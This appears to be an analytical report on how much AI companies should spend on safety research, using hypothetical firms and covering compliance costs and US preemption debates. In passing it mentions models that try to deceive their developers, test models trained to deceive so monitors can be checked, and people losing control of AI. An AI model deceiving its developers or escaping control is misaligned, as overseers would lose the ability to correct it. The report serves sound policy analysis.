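Economists can estimate how much a reduction in risk is worth and compare it with the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when deciding on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). This is a one-time sum, so a country could spread it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives.

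People would pay this much only if the money removed the risk. Jones therefore includes how well spending works:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of national income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values for all three,

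0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

In his full model, Jones lets the effectiveness of spending change with the amount spent. He assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years if nobody spends anything, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. This share is much higher than 1.8% mainly because η is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

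| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The starting risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

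The 80% row shows that very effective research can lower the best budget, because the country needs less money to remove most of the avoidable risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average answer was 8.1%, and in about two-thirds of cases the country should spend at least 1%. In a third of cases it should spend nothing. This happens roughly when

effectiveness × years × value of the avoidable risk < 1.

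With his main assumptions, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, where 0.6 means that removing the avoidable risk is worth 60% of a year's income. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the left side would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. Justifying a large budget therefore requires showing both that the risk is serious and that the money would reduce it, and nobody has measured η for AI safety research.

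In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger from AI, even if the risk is at the very low end of expert opinion. They call the current underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payments would make a good outcome certain, which no research program can guarantee. It therefore gives the most that society should pay for complete safety.

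A company can't set its budget from these percentages. One percent of US national income is about $290 billion a year, or 29 times what Calder spends on research and development. Even a well-run company has a reason to spend too little, because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who will never be its customers or shareholders. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would spread the cost across the industry.

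### Who should give up the compute

Gan asks a question closer to the one Calder faces. An AI company has a fixed amount of compute, so any extra for safety research has to come from its customers or its capability research. His model starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. It covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything.

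During this period there is some danger each month that people permanently lose control of AI. The danger grows as models become more capable, and safety research reduces all the danger still to come. With the 5% share, each month of research cuts later danger by about 8%. If s is the safety share, the speed of learning compared with that starting point is

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%).

The first half stands for what a company learns anyway, for example from watching its products in use. The other half depends on compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

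Suppose a regulator lets a company cut the service its customers would have received in those 18 months by 11.5%. If the company takes the same share of compute from customers throughout, it can spend 14.8% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it does most of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and returning to 5% halfway to the final level of capability, the probability falls to 51% for the same total loss of service. Early research works better because it reduces more of the later danger. It also takes less service away from customers, since the company has less compute and weaker models at that stage.

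When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the same approach lowers it to 14%. From 5%, it lowers it to 2.6%.

Moving a unit of compute to safety research from capability research cuts the danger 25% more than moving it from customers, because it also gives safety researchers extra time before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will no longer need at the end. If customers could use all that compute immediately, they lose a lot by waiting, so the compute for safety research should come from them now. If they couldn't, perhaps because the company built its data centers for training, some should come from capability research too.

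The answer also depends on how the company divides its compute at the start. If capability research takes more than about 64% of the compute, slowing it slightly is cheaper in either case. Gan thinks Anthropic is probably above this level because at least 73% of its compute spending didn't go to serving paying customers, though not all of that was research.

### What the percentages rest on

The 75% is an assumption rather than a forecast, and Gan took it from an example by the AI Futures Project. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40%, which comes from the same example. Because the model assumes that safety research works, it can't provide evidence that it does.

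The next table shows what happens to a fixed safety share of 14.5% when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

| Assumption | Catastrophe with a 5% safety share | Catastrophe with a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
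| The danger continues at full strength after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Nearly tripling the safety share lowers the probability by 20 percentage points if the research is very productive, but by only one point if it is unproductive. In the main case, the danger ends when AI reaches the final level, for example because an AI still under human control then helps to make its successors safe. If the danger doesn't end there, a larger research budget in those 18 months barely helps (last row).

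The model's results on timing seem more useful than its percentages. If knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, a company should do the research before it reaches a threshold like the ones IFP wants. Starting early would help less if today's findings stopped applying to stronger models, which may well happen.

### Calder's $10 billion

Calder spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including $150 million (1.5%) on research into severe risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, an advanced chip costs $20,000 a year to rent and run, and a quarter of the safety budget goes to staff and the rest to chips.

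| Share of the budget | Amount | Researchers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | 125 | 18,750 |
| 20% | $2 billion | 500 | 75,000 |
| One third | $3.33 billion | 833 | 125,000 |

With 5%, Calder could have a second group repeat every important experiment, and it could train test models to deceive and check whether its monitors detect it. Its present team of about 38 can't do either. If one such model costs $5 million to train, the chip budget in the first row would pay for 75 a year.

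Hiring would be the first obstacle to the larger budgets. If Calder spent a third of its budget on safety research, it would need 833 people, more than twice the estimated 373 who work full-time on safety at four leading companies combined. If it could double its team every year without lowering its standards, reaching that number would take about four and a half years. Calder could also hire people from its rivals, which would help it meet a legal minimum but add little to the world's safety research.

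Compute can replace some of the missing researchers. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent roughly the same time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. This suggests that a small team with a lot of compute could do far more than its size implies. But much safety research lacks the measurable score that this problem had. Calder would also be relying on AI to check whether AI is reliable, so people would still have to check the most important results.

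Calder can't quickly buy 125,000 extra chips either. Gan notes that Anthropic orders most of its compute years ahead and has usually had more demand than it could serve. If Calder is in the same position, most of next year's safety compute will have to come from chips it already uses for something else. A sudden jump from 1.5% to a third would probably lead to a lot of badly planned experiments. A minimum that rose over several years would give Calder time to hire people and order chips.

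Diminishing returns are another objection to a large share. If Gan's learning curve applied to Calder's budget, raising the share from 5% to 20% would speed up learning by half. Raising it further to a third would cost another $1.33 billion and add only 29 percentage points to that gain.

However, capability research has diminishing returns too. In Gan's model, its speed depends on the square root of the compute it gets. If Calder raised safety research from 5% of its budget to a third and spent the rest on capability research, safety learning would speed up by 79% and capability research would slow by only about 16%. For a company that assumes a serious risk of catastrophe, that looks worthwhile. The square roots are assumptions, though, and a company whose best safety ideas need very little compute would gain much less.

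### Relabelled spending

Once a law sets a minimum, the cheapest way to comply is to relabel existing spending as safety research. Calder also spends $600 million on making its products safer. If the law counted this, Calder would already be at 7.5% and could meet a 5% minimum without starting any new projects. To reach 20%, it might also count training its models to follow instructions.

The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could reliably separate safety research from capability research, since companies know much more about the work than regulators do and many projects combine both. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from all the work they count as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

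Publication makes cheating less attractive, but it can make the research worse. Calder wouldn't want to publish the code behind its best models, so its safety researchers might study older or simpler ones. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve other exceptions after seeing the full records. Some findings, such as a new way to get past the filters for biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish.

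Publishing doesn't prevent waste either. Calder could run an uninteresting experiment on ten times as many chips as the experiment needs, publish everything and meet its minimum. The option to donate compute helps, because an outside non-profit has no reason to waste it. A regulator could also ask independent researchers to review a sample of the published work each year, and raise the minimum only if they found the work useful.

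### Safety work that also improves capability

Even genuine safety research can speed up AI development. For instance, a method for identifying why a model makes mistakes may also help a company build a more capable model.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research required by its 25% minimum would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute in capability research. Since companies would have only 5% for capability research, this would double the effective amount. By Gan's square-root rule, capability would then advance about 41% faster than with the 5% alone. It would still advance much more slowly than today, at about 45% of the speed of a company that uses half its compute for capability research.

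Gan tested the same rate of spillover, with each unit of safety compute advancing capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. With the 14.5% safety share, the spillover raised the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. It also brought better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could have required more safety research without making customers wait longer than they would have without spillover. In this model, spillover is a reason to set a higher minimum for safety research. The result could differ if the spillover were much larger, or if a rival used the published findings to build a dangerous model.

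### Rules on results

A rule on safety spending measures effort rather than safety. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety research and still release a dangerous model, while a rival that spent 3% found a better method. Many people would therefore prefer a rule that sets how safe a company's work has to be and lets the company decide how to meet it.

The AI Futures Project agrees in principle and prefers a limit on risk, with compute shares as an easier first step. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Companies would have to make a case that they were below the limit, much like the safety case Calder writes before a release. This rule would reward choices that a spending minimum does not, such as using a less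 efficient but safer design, or withdrawing a model that tried to deceive its developers.

The group's example of a limit is a 1% risk per company per month. If three companies ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

The group admits that this is enormous compared with the limits in aviation, but thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve.

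Nobody could confirm from experience that the monthly risk of catastrophe is below 1%. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without a catastrophe, and the harm from a single failure could be permanent. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgment, and companies would press them to be generous. A hostile government could also use risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A required share of compute would apply equally to every company, so abuse would be easier to notice.

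Liability is another rule based on results, since courts can make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei argues that liability should continue alongside regulation and that neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. Amodei has warned that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Calder, with several billion dollars in revenue, could never pay for that, so a lawsuit could recover only a small part of the harm it might do.

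The best argument for a spending rule is that risk limits favor immediate protections over long-term research, a weakness the AI Futures Project itself points out. A company that has to keep its risk low this month will pay for filters, monitors and security, since these work immediately. It has much less reason to pay for a five-year project on how to read a model's motives, even if later models can't be safe without it. A spending minimum that counts only research on severe risks would protect funding for that kind of project.

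A legislature could therefore use result rules to decide whether Calder may train or release a model, and also require a small minimum of spending on published research into severe risks. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute now. The lower end would be a modest change for at least Anthropic, whose figure for July works out to roughly 3% to 4.4% of all its compute. The evidence for a minimum of one third is much weaker, and will stay weak until someone measures how much risk an extra dollar of safety research removes.

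## What compliance costs and how competition affects it

A minimum for spending on safety research would add to what companies already pay to comply with the law. Calder can absorb that cost far more easily than Pinnock, the fictional 50-person maker of hiring software, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size.

### Estimates for the EU's high-risk rules

The main estimate is older than the AI Act. Working for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, priced the requirements that the Commission was then planning. They imagined an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks each requirement would create, and added up staff time, outside services and new hires:

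| Requirement | Cost per product per year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. The researchers expected it to be around 36% lower by 2025, because companies would do some of this work anyway and would get better at the rest. They priced a new quality management system separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. An outside examination of one product would cost €16,800 to €23,000. The estimates exclude legal advice and consultants.

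People soon drew very different conclusions from these numbers. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost for a small company at up to €400,000. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the institute that led the original study, objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting for this and applying the 36% reduction lowers the €31 billion to about €2 billion. But the 10% is also a guess, and Voss (2022), a paper by a member of the European Parliament, quotes an admission that the real share is unknown.

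The €400,000 figure is easier to defend, at least for a company like Pinnock. CEPS suspected that Mueller had reached it by adding €330,000 and €71,400. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure was a maximum for companies of 100 people building a quality system from scratch, and that it came from the medical device industry. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left quality systems out of their total because most makers of AI systems already had one. That sounds right for a manufacturer of heart monitors, but a 50-person software company may well not have one.

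Later work doesn't settle the matter. Intellera (2022) built on the same 2021 study to estimate costs for small companies. The figures also predate the act's final text, the European standard on quality management, and hiring software that runs on a large language model.

### A first-year budget for Pinnock

Suppose Pinnock has one product and €8 million in revenue. The legal fees below are an assumption, and the other amounts come from the 2021 study.

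| Item | Has a suitable quality system | Starts from scratch, low | Starts from scratch, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time: set up the quality system | €0 | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| One-time: legal advice | €20,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Yearly: maintain the quality system | €0 extra | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Yearly: the five product requirements | €18,700 | €18,700 | €29,300 |
| **First year** | **€38,700** | **€303,100** | **€490,700** |
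| Share of revenue | 0.5% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| **Each later year** | **€18,700** | **€90,100** | **€100,700** |
| Share of revenue | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Pinnock can assess its own product, so the budget doesn't include an outside assessor. If Pinnock did need one, ten days of work would add about €24,000, based on the €2,390 a day that the certification company BSI (2025) charged to assess a quality system.

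The cost of the product requirements is the least reliable estimate. Pinnock's software probably cost much more than €170,000 to develop. If it cost €1 million and the 17% still applied, these requirements would cost about €172,000 a year, and the highest first-year total would rise to about €634,000, or 7.9% of revenue. The percentage probably falls for more expensive products, since writing instructions for a €1 million product doesn't take six times as long as for a €170,000 one. The simpler documentation and lighter quality rules for small companies should also reduce the cost, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

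If Pinnock starts from scratch, its first year of compliance costs about as much as employing three to five engineers, which could mean postponing a new product. A company with ten products could spread the cost of the same quality system across all of them.

### The burden on a frontier developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than other versions under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it estimated €644,000 for extra internal tests, €410,000 for outside tests, and €360,000 for documentation and a quality system. The total of about €1.4 million was 0.07% of the €2 billion it thought a company would need to invest in such a model. For a model a hundred times smaller, the share was 1.34%.

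The Future Society wanted binding rules for these models, so it had a reason to prefer a low estimate. However, it used San Francisco salaries and allowed for a second outside test, both of which raised the figure. The estimate doesn't cover the final act or the US state laws. Even if compliance cost ten times the estimate, it would still be less than 1% of the investment.

Calder's compliance budget is much larger, at $50 million a year. If its revenue is $5 billion, that is 1% of revenue, compared with 3.8% to 6.1% for Pinnock in its first year, starting from scratch. In later years the two companies spend nearly the same share of revenue, so Pinnock's disadvantage comes mainly from the cost of getting started. Loans, shared templates or a subsidized quality system would therefore help small companies more than weaker rules on bias testing would.

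### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides a way to test whether compliance costs drive business towards large companies. According to Voss, when the Commission proposed the law, it counted what companies would save from having one law across Europe but not what they would pay to comply. Economists had to measure the effects afterwards.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration*, published in 2023. Soon after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. A standard measure of concentration among those vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share relative to smaller rivals. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising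 vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the apps to GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Leaving a neglected app in a store costs almost nothing, so the apps that disappeared may have mattered little to users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

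The result for vendors applies fairly well to hiring software. An employer that could be liable for a bad tool may prefer a well-known supplier with a large legal department, even if Pinnock's software is fairer. The app result applies less well, because the GDPR covers nearly everyone who handles personal data, while the high-risk rules cover only certain uses of AI. The comparison is weakest for frontier models, because the state laws reserve their most expensive duties for large frontier developers, and few start-ups could afford to train a frontier model anyway.

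### Why competing companies cut safety work

Calder's compliance costs are small compared with the $600 million it spends on making its products safer. Safety work also delays releases and takes computing power from other uses, which gives rivals a chance to get ahead. Suppose Calder has one rival, Sorrel, and each earns $500 million a year in profit if both do careful safety work. A company that cuts this work saves $50 million and, if its rival stays careful, also wins customers worth $150 million from that rival by releasing models sooner. But each company that cuts makes a serious accident more likely, and because an accident would drive customers away from both, each cut reduces both companies' expected profit by $120 million.

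| Profit in millions of dollars | Sorrel stays careful | Sorrel cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Calder stays careful | Calder 500, Sorrel 500 | Calder 230, Sorrel 580 |
| Calder cuts | Calder 580, Sorrel 230 | Calder 310, Sorrel 310 |

Whatever Sorrel does, Calder earns $80 million more by cutting: 580 instead of 500, or 310 instead of 230. Sorrel faces the same choice, so both cut and each ends up with 310, although both would have preferred 500. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is the money saved, b the value of the customers won and d the expected loss that one company's cutting causes each of them, the trap exists when

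c ÷ 2 < d < b + c.

Here that is 25 < 120 < 200. The table omits the public's losses, so cutting could be far worse for society than for either company.

A rule can keep Calder and Sorrel from cutting safety if it binds both companies and the expected penalty for cutting exceeds $80 million. A single California penalty of $1 million is too small to deter either company. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost Calder $150 million, which is enough if Calder thinks it has a better than 53% chance of paying in full. A rule that binds only Calder leaves it worse off, earning $230 million while Sorrel earns $580 million.

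Real companies can watch each other for years and retaliate, which makes cooperation easier than in the table, where each company chooses once and in secret. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both cite their rivals' behavior in their safety policies as a reason to relax some commitments, so the pressure in the table also exists in practice.

### When safety sells and when companies ask for rules

The trap disappears if customers reward careful companies. Suppose the $150 million in business moved from the company that cuts safety to the one that doesn't. If Sorrel stayed careful, Calder would earn $500 million by staying careful too and $280 million by cutting. If Sorrel cut first, Calder would earn $530 million by staying careful and $310 million by following. Calder would earn more by staying careful in either case, even without a law requiring it.

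Customers do reward some kinds of safety. The Future Society noted that developers already trained their models to filter harmful speech, partly because users wanted it. Pinnock's customers in New York City need a bias audit, so a fairer ranking makes its software easier to sell. In both cases the customer would notice the problem or be held responsible for it. A law firm that buys access to Heron gets no visible benefit from Calder's protection against biological weapons, and it would suffer no more than anyone else from an attack. Sales are therefore likely to be a weak incentive to reduce the catastrophic risks in the state laws.

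Some companies have asked for rules, which is consistent with the table for companies that want 500 but expect 310. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A less generous explanation is that a large company may welcome rules it already mostly follows because they cost newcomers more.

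AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Without one, rivals who agree to hold back products may be breaking the law. But an agreement that lets Calder and Sorrel both earn 500 could also let them raise prices, so any exemption should be narrow and public.

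Other companies resist. xAI asked a court to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and the state has urged an appeals court to uphold that decision (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and generally. One company that does the minimum can keep competitive pressure on all the others, which is a good reason to want a rule that covers everyone, though Americans disagree about who should write it.

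### One national rule or many state rules

For frontier developers, the state laws are already close to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine describes their three definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. Calder could follow the strictest version of each duty everywhere, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the Illinois audit, and the combined employee protections of Illinois and California. It would then need only one version of Heron, though it would still have to file with three governments. Future laws are a stronger reason for concern about cost. If ten states each required a separate $4 million audit, Calder would pay $40 million a year for ten reports on much the same evidence.

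President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating more six months later. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed.

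Only Congress can override the state laws outright. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect the three frontier laws most, since it would replace them with similar federal duties.

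In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers one part of that draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a narrower override, limited to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It mentions no three-year limit. The Senate is negotiating its own bill, but in September Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far it should go.

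The White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument is serious because Calder trains Heron once for the whole country, so one state's rule about training would in effect bind people in the other 49 states, who never voted for it.

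Bullock probably makes the strongest case for federal rules, though he opposes the June draft as written. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, which would be another version of Calder and Sorrel's problem. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and build expertise that no state can match. This would take time, so he wants Congress to start before an emergency.

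Opponents of preemption reply that states act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". Three years is also a long time in this field. Safety frameworks went from a new idea to a legal requirement in California in about that time.

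The draft's wording adds to the risk because, as Bullock notes, no existing law of this kind uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Trahan's office has said that the draft would also override California's law on disclosing training data. Bullock would accept Congress replacing the states' rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal ones if it left other state laws alone.

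The main alternative is a federal minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. It would bind xAI and OpenAI equally across the country, which the payoff table shows is needed, and would still let states try new rules. Illinois could require an audit only because it was free to go further than California. The drawback is that the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone, and companies would have to follow every change.

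Congress could reduce the duplication without overriding state law. All three state laws let companies comply through a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Illinois also requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. California's provision covers only incident reports, so its legislature would have to widen it. Calder could then follow one set of federal rules, but only if they were as strong as the states' own.
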